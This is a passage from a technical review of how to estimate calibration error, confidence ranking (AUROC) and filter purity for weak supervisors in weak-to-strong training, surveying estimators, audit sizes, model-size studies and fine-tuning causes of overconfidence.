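Kumar and colleagues' main remedy is an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected contribution of chance. It works with squared gaps. For a bin with $n_k$ labels, mean confidence $\bar c_k$ and observed accuracy $\bar r_k$, the debiased squared gap is

$$(\bar c_k - \bar r_k)^2 - \frac{\bar r_k (1-\bar r_k)}{n_k - 1}$$

The subtracted term is the usual unbiased estimate of the sampling variance of the accuracy. Suppose a bin has a confidence of 0.8 and 14 of its 20 labels are right. The squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.011, so chance could explain the whole gap. If 140 of 200 labels are right, the correction is 0.001, and the remaining gap is about 0.095 after taking the square root.

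To estimate the error to within a constant factor, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of labels that grows with the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the debiased estimator needs a number that grows only with the square root of the number of bins. It can therefore use finer bins with the same number of labels, although it still cannot detect errors that cancel inside a bin.

No equally simple correction exists for the absolute gaps in ordinary ECE. Kumar and colleagues propose simulating new accuracies around the observed ones, measuring how much the ECE rises on average, and subtracting that rise. In tests on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this brought the estimates closer to the value on the full evaluation set, especially with many bins or few labels. But the correction is partial. In the bin with 14 right out of 20, it lowers the gap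 only from 0.10 to about 0.08. Debiased estimates can also be slightly negative.

Roelofs and colleagues set the number of bins from the data. Their monotonic sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It then computes the calibration error with the last number of bins that met this condition. They tested the sweep on data simulated from curves fitted to the outputs of ten image classifiers, so they knew the true error. The sweep's mean absolute bias was 31% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues also used the sweep and the standard ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each classifier. Using the sweep led to the best method for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard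 ECE.

The sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. That is doubtful for a weak supervisor, since part of the goal is to find out whether its confidence ranks labels correctly. Suppose confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 but accuracy is 70% throughout. The true ECE is 0.10. When the sweep tries two bins, the lower-confidence bin will be more accurate by chance in about half of all samples. In those samples, the sweep falls back to a single bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both about 0.70, so the estimated error is close to 0.

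### Could chance alone explain the result?

Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend a test. Their procedure, consistency resampling, goes as follows:

1. Draw a new set of confidences at random, with replacement, from the observed ones.
2. For each, simulate whether the label is right, using the confidence as the probability.
3. Compute the ECE of this simulated dataset, which is perfectly calibrated by construction.
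4. Repeat many times and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as high as the real one.

The resulting share is a p-value for the hypothesis of perfect calibration. The simulated ECEs have the same upward bias as the observed one, so the comparison is fair at any sample size. A model can pass the test with a higher ECE than a model that fails it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses similar resamples to draw bands on a reliability diagram. The bands show how far a calibrated model's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance.

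With thousands of labels, a calibration test may reject a supervisor whose miscalibration is too small to matter, and with 50 labels almost any supervisor will pass. A confidence interval for ECE is more useful. However, an ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes ECE on random resamples of the checked labels, won't remove the bias, because each resample adds new noise to gaps between confidence and accuracy that noise has already inflated.

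*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval for the squared calibration error from a debiased estimator. Intervals are harder to derive for absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, because the absolute value is not differentiable at zero, and a calibrated model's gaps are zero. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) constructs intervals for this case that are valid in large samples.

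### Estimators without bins

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between correctness and confidence, giving more weight to labels with nearby scores. The resulting error depends on the width of the averaging window and never increases as the window widens, so there is exactly one width at which the error equals the width. Smooth ECE is that value. It differs from the smooth calibration error (smCE) in the theorems on proper losses.

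Smoothing removes the choice of bins and the sudden jumps of ordinary ECE. In one example, Błasiok and Nakkiran obtain 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 ± 0.016 with smoothing. But smoothing still blends nearby scores. For supervisor B, the chosen width is 0.278, far wider than the gap between scores of 0.95 and 0.99, and smooth ECE is also 0.278, the same as ECE with ten bins.

A newer method comes from Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*. It starts from the same fact as Gopalan and Hu's formula, that ECE is the largest average of $b(c)(r-c)$ over functions $b$ between −1 and 1. The best $b$ is +1 where the supervisor is underconfident and −1 where it is overconfident. Ordinary ECE in effect chooses these signs bin by bin on the same labels that it then averages, so it mistakes noise for miscalibration. V-ECE splits the checked labels into five parts, learns a recalibration curve from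 four of them, and uses the curve to predict the signs on the fifth. After each part has had its turn, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(r_i - c_i)$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the curve lies above $c_i$ and −1 if it lies below. Where the curve predicts the wrong sign, the estimate goes down. On average it therefore cannot exceed the true error, apart from a small effect of replacing negative totals with zero. The same data also yield separate estimates of overconfidence and underconfidence.

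Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. They simulated labels from calibration curves fitted to real outcomes, so the true error was known. For absolute gaps, most estimators that learn and evaluate on the same labels overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. V-ECE's median estimate was 84% of the true value.

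V-ECE did not clearly outperform simpler methods, since 15 equal-mass bins were statistically tied with its default version on absolute gaps. Many of the classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true calibration error of 0.012, and the test sets had at least 915 labels. These conditions differ from those of a badly calibrated supervisor with 200 checked labels. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting.

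### True labels for unlabelled data

All of these estimators require true labels, but a weak supervisor is used because true labels are missing. Burns and colleagues could check their supervisors because they had true labels for all their data and withheld them from the student. In real use, the labels that trained the supervisor cannot be used for this check, since it may have memorised them. Labels held out from training are better, but the pool may differ from the held-out data. Kumar and colleagues left open whether a model can stay calibrated on new data without labels from that data.

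Calibration error can be estimated with an audit, in which someone finds the true labels for a random sample of the pool. Checking only the easiest items would overstate accuracy. The auditor also has to be reliable. Suppose a two-class supervisor reports 95% confidence and is right on 95% of items, while the auditor makes random mistakes on 5% of items. The two will agree on only 90.5% of the labels, so the supervisor will look overconfident by 4.5 percentage points. Auditor error is a serious limit on tasks that people cannot check well, which are the tasks that motivated weak-to-strong research.

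The size of the audit limits how small a calibration error it can detect. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 labels, and with fewer than 500 labels, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. They measured error as the root mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is at least as large as ordinary ECE. Both the sweep and the standard estimator had these limits, although the sweep missed real miscalibration less often.

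Coarser measures need fewer labels. With 500 labels and 80% accuracy, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±3.5 percentage points. The size of that difference is a lower bound on ECE, and it often suffices to reveal a grossly overconfident supervisor. The purity of a filtered set is also easy to measure. If 90% of the kept labels are right, checking 400 of them at random gives an interval of ±3 points, with no bins and no assumption about calibration. The cut-off must be fixed beforehand, because choosing it on the same labels inflates the purity estimate.

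### AUROC needs an interval too

Unlike ECE, a sample AUROC is right on average, but it can still be far off in a small sample. Consider a score with no ranking ability at all and no ties. With $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong labels, its sample AUROC has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_r + n_w + 1}{12\, n_r\, n_w}}$$

In an audit of 100 labels with 20 errors, the AUROC of a useless confidence score has a standard error of 0.07, so it will fall between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of samples. With only 5 errors, the range widens to between 0.24 and 0.76. With 1,000 labels and 200 errors, it narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54. The number of errors matters more than the size of the audit, so ranking quality is hardest to measure for the most accurate supervisors.

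For scores that do rank, one can resample the checked labels with replacement and recompute AUROC on each resample. When comparing two confidence scores on the same labels, each resample should use the same items for both, because the difference between their AUROCs is usually less noisy than either AUROC alone.

### What a study should report

Most model developers report none of this. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result. That would be an improvement, but a calibration score isn't enough to judge a weak supervisor, because supervisor A has an ECE of 0 and is still useless as a filter. Nakkiran and colleagues include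 smooth ECE, mean confidence, accuracy and a histogram of the confidences on each reliability diagram for their language models. The histogram would make a supervisor like A easy to identify.

A study of a weak supervisor should report, for each task, at least accuracy, ECE, AUROC and purity at the coverage it uses. The last column below shows roughly what precision to expect from a random audit of 500 labels when the supervisor is 80% accurate.

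| Measure | Details to give with it | Precision with 500 checked labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How the audit sample was drawn | ±0.035 |
| ECE | Estimator, number and type of bins, top-label or classwise, interval | Upward bias of up to 0.045 for a calibrated supervisor, with ten equal-mass bins and no correction |
| AUROC | Numbers of right and wrong labels, interval | ±0.06 for a score near chance level |
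| Purity | Coverage, how the cut-off was chosen, interval | ±0.04 if the filter keeps half the labels and 90% of those are right |

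## Surveys of trained models by size and architecture

Auditing 500 labels for every candidate supervisor takes work, so it would help to know in advance whether a small model's confidence is less reliable than a large one's. Several groups have looked for such a pattern by measuring many already-trained models. Larger models are usually more accurate, but whether they are also better calibrated, and whether their confidence better separates correct answers from errors, depends on the data, the model family and the answer format. Discussions of size often merge these three claims.

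### Calibration on familiar data

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that larger image classifiers tended to be worse calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues checked whether this was still true of newer classifiers. They measured accuracy and ECE on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and released results for 180 models from 16 families, each made up of models that share a design and differ mainly in size.

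The best new families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older classifiers such as AlexNet, the weak supervisor in Burns and colleagues' image experiment. But AlexNet has 62.4 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than the 25.5 million in the smallest network in BiT, one of the newer families.

Within most families, the larger members had lower error rates but slightly higher ECE. For example, the larger of two vision transformers (ViTs), which apply to images the network design behind most language models, had an error rate of 11.8%, against 19.4% for the smaller one, but an ECE of 0.017, against 0.010. Both ECEs are small. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 images into 100 bins of 400, and in a bin that size, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would show a gap of about 0.012 between confidence and accuracy by chance alone. The smaller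 ViT is therefore hard to tell apart from a perfectly calibrated model. Chance doesn't explain the larger ViT's higher ECE, because it inflates ECE more for less accurate models.

That bias can determine the result when calibration errors are this small. Among BiT networks, ECE and error rate had a nearly linear relationship after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. But Minderer and colleagues found that the direction of the relationship depended on the number of bins.

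*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) is the largest survey of this kind and measured 523 ImageNet classifiers. Across all of them, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or parameter count. The best-calibrated ViT, with an ECE of 0.0054, was in the smallest size class of its family.

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) compares four text classifiers on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which continuation of a sentence is most plausible. Two of them, DA and ESIM, are small and not pretrained. The other two, BERT and RoBERTa, are transformers pretrained on large text collections and then fine-tuned on the task. The table gives ECE first on new items from the training dataset, then on a different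 dataset for the same task.

| Model | Parameters | Inference | Paraphrase | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 million | 0.010 / 0.088 | 0.034 / 0.098 | 0.060 / 0.404 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 0.013 / 0.128 | 0.037 / 0.084 | 0.070 / 0.196 |
| BERT | 110 million | 0.025 / 0.070 | 0.027 / 0.085 | 0.025 / 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 0.019 / 0.036 | 0.023 / 0.096 | 0.018 / 0.119 |

On familiar inference items, the smallest model had the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy, at 84.6% against RoBERTa's 91.2%. On the other two tasks, the two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, were better calibrated than DA and ESIM. This can't be attributed to their size, because they also differ from DA and ESIM in design and pretraining. RoBERTa has the same number of parameters as BERT but had more pretraining, and it was better calibrated on familiar data in all three tasks.

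Dan and Roth (2021) compared pretrained transformers of different sizes in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) summarises their result as smaller models giving more reliable predictions. This result applies only to in-domain data. It agrees with what Minderer and colleagues found within most families of image models, but not with the near-zero correlations that Galil and colleagues found.

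### Calibration when the data change

Dan and Roth found that larger models tend to be better calibrated outside the training domain. Minderer and colleagues saw the same reversal with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Error rates and ECE rose with severity, but more slowly for larger models. At high severity, the larger models in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling.

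Question answering gives a similar result. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested UnifiedQA, a language model fine-tuned on a range of question-answering datasets, on multiple-choice datasets outside its fine-tuning data. Going from 3 to 11 billion parameters raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.6% and lowered ECE from 0.095 to 0.067. On a harder set of exam questions, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 47.9% and ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.175. Two smaller models with the same fine-tuning, BART (0.4 billion parameters) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion), had higher ECEs of 0.166 and 0.243 on the first group of datasets. They also differ from UnifiedQA in design and pretraining data, so the comparison between the 3- and 11-billion-parameter models is more informative about the effect of size.

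Some of this advantage follows from accuracy alone. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so overconfidence can add at most 0.05 to ECE at 95% accuracy, but up to 0.40 at 60% accuracy. If a small model loses more accuracy on unfamiliar data, it can also be more overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues plot this limit for overconfident language models and find little correlation between accuracy and calibration error apart from the effect of this limit.

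The reversal matters for weak supervision because the pool often differs from the supervisor's training data. A small supervisor can look well calibrated on held-out items but be badly overconfident on the pool. In the continuation task, DA's ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.404 when the dataset changed, and RoBERTa's rose from 0.018 to 0.119.

### Language models and the format of the question

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, offers the cleanest comparison of sizes. It tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters that shared one architecture and training setup. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and accuracy improved too. But across tasks, there was no visible relationship between accuracy and calibration, so the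 larger models' better calibration is probably not just a result of their higher accuracy.

These results depend on how the question is formatted. Kadavath and colleagues listed the options with letters in the prompt, so that the model could answer with a single token instead of splitting its probability among different wordings. Adding five solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and made calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

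Nakkiran and colleagues found that larger models were not better calibrated on open-ended questions. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics, and measured confidence by how much 50 sampled answers agreed in meaning. When answering directly, base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Calibration error in these base models was also uncorrelated with accuracy.

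The two findings are compatible because they concern different scores. A multiple-choice model has to match its answer to a letter, and small models may do this less reliably than they produce the answer itself. Sampling answers instead of reading off letter probabilities may therefore be worthwhile for a weak supervisor below 3 billion parameters, although 50 samples per item take far more compute than one prediction.

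A recent survey of small open models shows no orderly effect of size. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, examined 15 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For five of them, all instruction-tuned, they report ECE from token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 22.7% | 0.085 |
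| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 29.4% | 0.192 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 billion | 15.7% | 0.497 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 27.5% | 0.125 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 25.9% | 0.315 |

The smallest of the five models has the lowest ECE, but five models from five developers can't show whether ECE rises or falls with size. ECE also depends on how the probabilities of the answer letters are normalised. A different method changed it by 0.149 on average, more than the difference between Llama and Phi.

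The prompt also had a large effect on accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text to be classified, the same five models lost 6 to 47 percentage points of accuracy on two short-text classification tasks. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on news topics. An audit of a language model's labels therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

### Does confidence rank errors better in larger models?

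Galil and colleagues computed AUROC from softmax confidence for all 523 classifiers and found values from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The Spearman correlation between AUROC and accuracy, which can run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.03. Across the whole collection, then, more accurate models were hardly better at assigning higher confidence to their correct predictions than to their errors.

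Within single families the correlations are often strong, but they point in different directions. In this selection from their results, a positive number means that larger models do better:

| Family | Models | Size and AUROC | Size and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT | 31 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
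| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |

Larger XCiTs are better calibrated but worse at ranking, and the reverse is true of DLAs. Among the 15 families with at least ten models, larger models tend to rank better in nine and to be better calibrated in eight. In nine of the 15, one tends to improve with size while the other worsens. Calibration and ranking tend to improve together across the whole collection, but the correlation between AUROC and ECE (−0.44) is too weak to infer one from the other.

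A more accurate model can be a worse supervisor if its confidence ranks its answers poorly. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but no cut-off on EfficientNet's confidence gives a purity above 95%, because some of its errors are among its most confident answers. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% purity at every coverage below 50%, so it would be the better supervisor for producing a small, clean set of labels. The best ViT in the survey reached 99% purity at 47% coverage.

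Within a model family, the more accurate model is usually the better choice, even if it is slightly less well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared a large and a small BiT network in a setting where users can reject the least confident predictions for a fixed penalty. The large network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.009 higher, and its total penalty was lower at every rejection rate up to 70%. This shows that the large network's kept predictions were more often correct when at least 30% were kept. Minderer and colleagues interpret the result as accuracy outweighing calibration, but calibration can't affect a filter that keeps a fixed share of the predictions.

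These surveys offer little evidence on whether larger language models' confidence is better at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. Kadavath and colleagues trained models, on trivia questions only, to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On other kinds of task, the AUROC of these predictions generally rose with model size. But the predictions, like a probe's, depend on additional training on true labels, and the result doesn't carry over to the probabilities that an ordinary weak supervisor attaches to its labels.

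### AUROC compares different errors

Two models' AUROCs are computed from different sets of right and wrong labels, even on the same items, because the models make different mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 items and, in order of falling confidence, the first 70 labels are right, the next 10 are wrong and the last 20 are right. Its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.78. A second supervisor has the same confidences but also gets the last 20 wrong. Its accuracy is 70%, but its AUROC is 1 because every right label scores above every wrong one. If the same number of most-confident labels is kept from each supervisor, the second's are never more accurate than the first's, whatever that number is.

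Galil and colleagues reject an objection of this kind. They argue that a real model's confidences would change along with its answers, and that a model which perfectly separates its errors from its correct answers deserves the higher score. The second argument fairly describes the score, but it doesn't help a filter in the example above. Their empirical evidence is stronger. The classifier with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate of the 523, and the correlation of 0.03 would be hard to explain if AUROC generally rewarded inaccuracy.

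The problem may be greater for language models. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether sampled answers were true, answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judging model. A small supervisor could therefore have a fairly high AUROC partly because many of its errors are easy to detect. Comparing candidate supervisors by purity at the intended coverage, on the same items, avoids this problem because purity depends on both accuracy and ranking.

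### Size, data and training recipe vary together

Developers rarely change only the size of a model. Galil and colleagues' survey included 28 XCiTs with ordinary training and 28 trained by distillation, in which a model also learns from another model's outputs. The correlation between size and AUROC was −0.79 in the first group and 0.35 in the second. A survey of only one group would have given the wrong impression of how size relates to AUROC in this architecture.

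Some families are also very small. With four models, a correlation of 1 or −1 appears by chance in one case out of twelve. In the PiT family, the correlation between size and calibration is 1 among the four models with ordinary training and −1 among the four trained with distillation.

Minderer and colleagues separated some of these factors by retraining BiT. More pretraining data made little difference to calibration. The smallest BiT had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling when pretrained on 1.3, 12.8 and 300 million images. Longer pretraining of a larger BiT lowered its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. They suspect that architecture explains much of the remaining difference in calibration between models.

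Architecture alone can't explain ranking performance, because only some ViT training recipes produced excellent results in the 523-model survey. Galil and colleagues compared the recipes' optimisers, image augmentations and pretraining data but didn't find the cause. Two of the successful ViTs, with just 22 and 36 million parameters, had a higher AUROC than Plex L, a large modified ViT pretrained on four billion images specifically to give good uncertainty estimates.

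## Training experiments on overconfidence in fine-tuned classifiers

Galil and colleagues could not tell which part of a training recipe made some classifiers good at ranking correct predictions above errors by confidence, because the recipes in their survey differed in several ways at once. Retraining one model with a single change is a better way to find causes. Most such experiments are designed to explain why classifiers become overconfident, and a few also measure how the remedies affect this ranking.

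### How confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

Take a two-class classifier and call the difference between its two logits the margin. A margin of $m$ gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose the classifier already gets every training item right, each with a margin of 3. If training now doubles the parameters of the last layer, every margin becomes 6. No label changes, but the training loss falls by about 95%. On new items, of which the classifier gets 90% right, the loss goes up:

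| | Margin 3 | Margin 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Loss on training items (all right) | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Loss on new items (90% right) | 0.349 | 0.602 |
| ECE on new items | 0.053 | 0.098 |

Training minimizes only the loss on training items, so it keeps enlarging the margins. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that cross-entropy reaches zero only when the weights are infinite, so this process has no natural stopping point.

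They tracked this process in a ResNet-50, a common image network, over 350 epochs (passes over the training set) on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten, the average loss on test images began to rise, and so did ECE. The rise in loss came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

Doubling the margins produces the same pattern, so the pattern is not enough to conclude that the network was losing its ability to tell right from wrong. The loss on a right answer falls from 0.049 to 0.002 and the loss on a wrong one rises from 3.05 to 6.00, but in a two-class task the order of the confidences doesn't change. Overconfidence of this kind makes a fixed confidence cut-off unreliable but doesn't affect a filter that keeps the most confident half. Real training doesn't stretch all margins equally, so it may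 also change the ranking, which has to be measured separately.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-100, varying the number of layers in a ResNet with 64 filters per layer and the number of filters in one with 14 layers. Adding layers or filters tended to lower the error rate but substantially raised expected calibration error (ECE), although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals passed between layers, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both high and low learning rates.

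The fourth feature was weight decay, a penalty on large weights that directly opposes the growth of the margins. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

The same conflict appeared within a single training run. The test error of a 110-layer ResNet fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss was getting worse, so stopping early enough to keep the probabilities from deteriorating would have given up those two points of accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues likewise found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ECE on validation data improved calibration but significantly raised test error. For a weak supervisor whose labels go through a top-half filter, losing accuracy to improve calibration is not worthwhile unless ranking also improves.

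### Fine-tuned language models

Results from image networks trained from scratch may not carry over to fine-tuned language models, because pretraining has already taught these models much of what the task requires. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) varied six factors in T5 and RoBERTa, including training steps, number of examples, number of trainable parameters and model size. The tasks were sentiment analysis, natural language inference and two kinds of topic classification.

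Fine-tuning in these experiments has two phases. In the first, accuracy and confidence both rise, and expected calibration error (ECE) goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the second, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows. More training steps push a model into the second phase, and extra capacity can too. Enlarging adapters, which are small trainable modules inside an otherwise frozen network, raised ECE while accuracy stayed flat. With soft prompts, a weaker method that trains only a few artificial input tokens, extra parameters raised both accuracy and confidence, and ECE fell.

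Model size showed the same pattern. Larger T5 models, up to 3 billion parameters, had lower ECE on sentiment and inference, where they were also clearly more accurate. On one of the topic tasks, accuracy had already reached its ceiling, and increasing size only made the models more confident. This may explain some of the disagreement among surveys of model size. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared large and base versions of five pretrained models and found that the large versions had slightly higher ECE on familiar data but much lower ECE in commonsense reasoning.

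Average confidence on errors measures overconfidence, and it can change while AUROC stays the same. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Chen and colleagues' most pessimistic conclusion, that these models mostly do not know what they don't know. They based that conclusion on confidence in wrong answers, which rose throughout training. In their two-class test on toxic comments, T5's average confidence was 82% on its errors and 96% on its correct answers. Temperature scaling lowered the first figure to 73% but left AUROC unchanged, because in a two-class task it cannot change how any two items rank by confidence.

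*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that RoBERTa was well calibrated at its pretraining task, predicting masked words. The paper attributes the later miscalibration to full fine-tuning, which makes the model forget its pretrained features.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that the choice of fine-tuning data also affects calibration. They sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then built six training sets of equal size with different mixtures of known and unknown questions. The more known questions a set contained, the worse the calibration. On unknown questions, test accuracy and confidence rose together. On known questions alone, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, because further training on questions the model already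 gets right does little except increase its margin.

Deleting 25% of the known items improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues had more success with a penalty on high confidence that applied only to items the model already fitted well. It reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% over seven tasks.

### Low-rank fine-tuning on small datasets

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each chosen one. In LLaMA2-7B this leaves about 6 million trainable parameters out of 7 billion. Training so few parameters does not prevent overfitting. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with LoRA on six question-answering datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples each. The table gives accuracy and ECE after 5,000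 training steps, with four examples per step. Its last two columns come from a second set of runs, which held back a fifth of the training data for validation and used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE after 5,000 steps | ECE at best checkpoint | Same, with Bayesian correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 67.4% | 0.312 | 0.308 | 0.078 |
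| ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 0.310 | 0.261 | 0.075 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 73.4% | 0.230 | 0.249 | 0.048 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.035 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 0.134 | 0.089 | 0.034 |
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.019 |

On the small WinoGrande set, the model was right on two thirds of the items, but its average confidence was close to 99%. Choosing the most accurate checkpoint barely helped there. That set has 640 examples, so the model saw each one about 31 times in 5,000 steps, whereas BoolQ has about 9,400 and the model saw each about twice. Repetition probably explains part of the difference in ECE, but BoolQ was also the task with the highest accuracy, which limits how far confidence can exceed accuracy.

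The correction, called Laplace-LoRA, starts from the fine-tuned model. It estimates how sharply the training objective rises as the LoRA weights move away from their final values, and fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights that is wider where the objective is flatter. It then averages predictions over weights drawn from this distribution, which lowers confidence on items where the draws disagree. Unlike a single temperature, this correction varies by item, so it could in principle improve the ranking of labels by confidence. Yang and colleagues' comparisons use accuracy, ECE and log loss, which don't isolate ranking.

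The correction also helped less when the test data differed from the fine-tuning data. After the model was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, the correction reduced its ECE on law exam questions from 0.352 to 0.247.

Papers on later variants report similar gains. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reduced ECE by up to 84% in models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. *C-LoRA* (2025) improved LLaMA2-7B's calibration on six commonsense datasets but slightly reduced its accuracy. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning gave RoBERTa, a smaller model, about the same calibration. Freezing one of LoRA's two thin matrices lowered both ECE and accuracy, much as heavy weight decay did in Guo and colleagues' ResNet.

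### Why the supervisor labels a held-out half

A well-fitted supervisor is both confident and right on its own training items. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several methods, and every resulting model reached near-perfect training accuracy and near-zero training ECE. Their calibration on test images differed, but a reliability diagram drawn from training items would have shown them all as well calibrated.

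The training items also can't be used to measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors, because AUROC is undefined when there are no errors. If some of the training labels are wrong, a supervisor that has memorised them gives them the same high confidence as the rest. A probe trained on these items has the same problem, because it needs examples of the supervisor's mistakes to learn from. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, make this objection to methods that train an error detector on a classifier's own training set.

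Burns and colleagues had each supervisor label only the half of the data it had not been trained on, because otherwise the weak labels would have been close to copies of the true ones, and the supervisor's confidence would have carried no information about whether a label was correct. A random split was not quite enough, because they had turned each multiple-choice question into several true-or-false items, one per answer option. A supervisor that had seen the right option in training could label the others false without any knowledge of the subject. Burns and colleagues therefore kept all items with the same question or premise in the same half.

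### Focal loss, label smoothing and the cost to ranking

Several remedies change the loss so that training has less to gain from extreme confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each item by a factor that shrinks as the item becomes easy:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true class and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 3$, the gradient from an item at $p = 0.1$ is 1.3 times as large as under cross-entropy, while the gradient from an item at $p = 0.9$ is only 0.004 times as large. Once the network has fitted an item, the loss therefore does almost nothing to enlarge the margin further. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the late rise in test loss on misclassified images was much smaller than under cross-entropy.

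However, focal loss is not a proper loss. If a label is right 90% of the time, the confidence that minimises the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is about 0.65. Focal loss calibrates overfitted networks because this underconfidence roughly cancels the overconfidence caused by overfitting, so it could leave a supervisor that has not overfitted underconfident.

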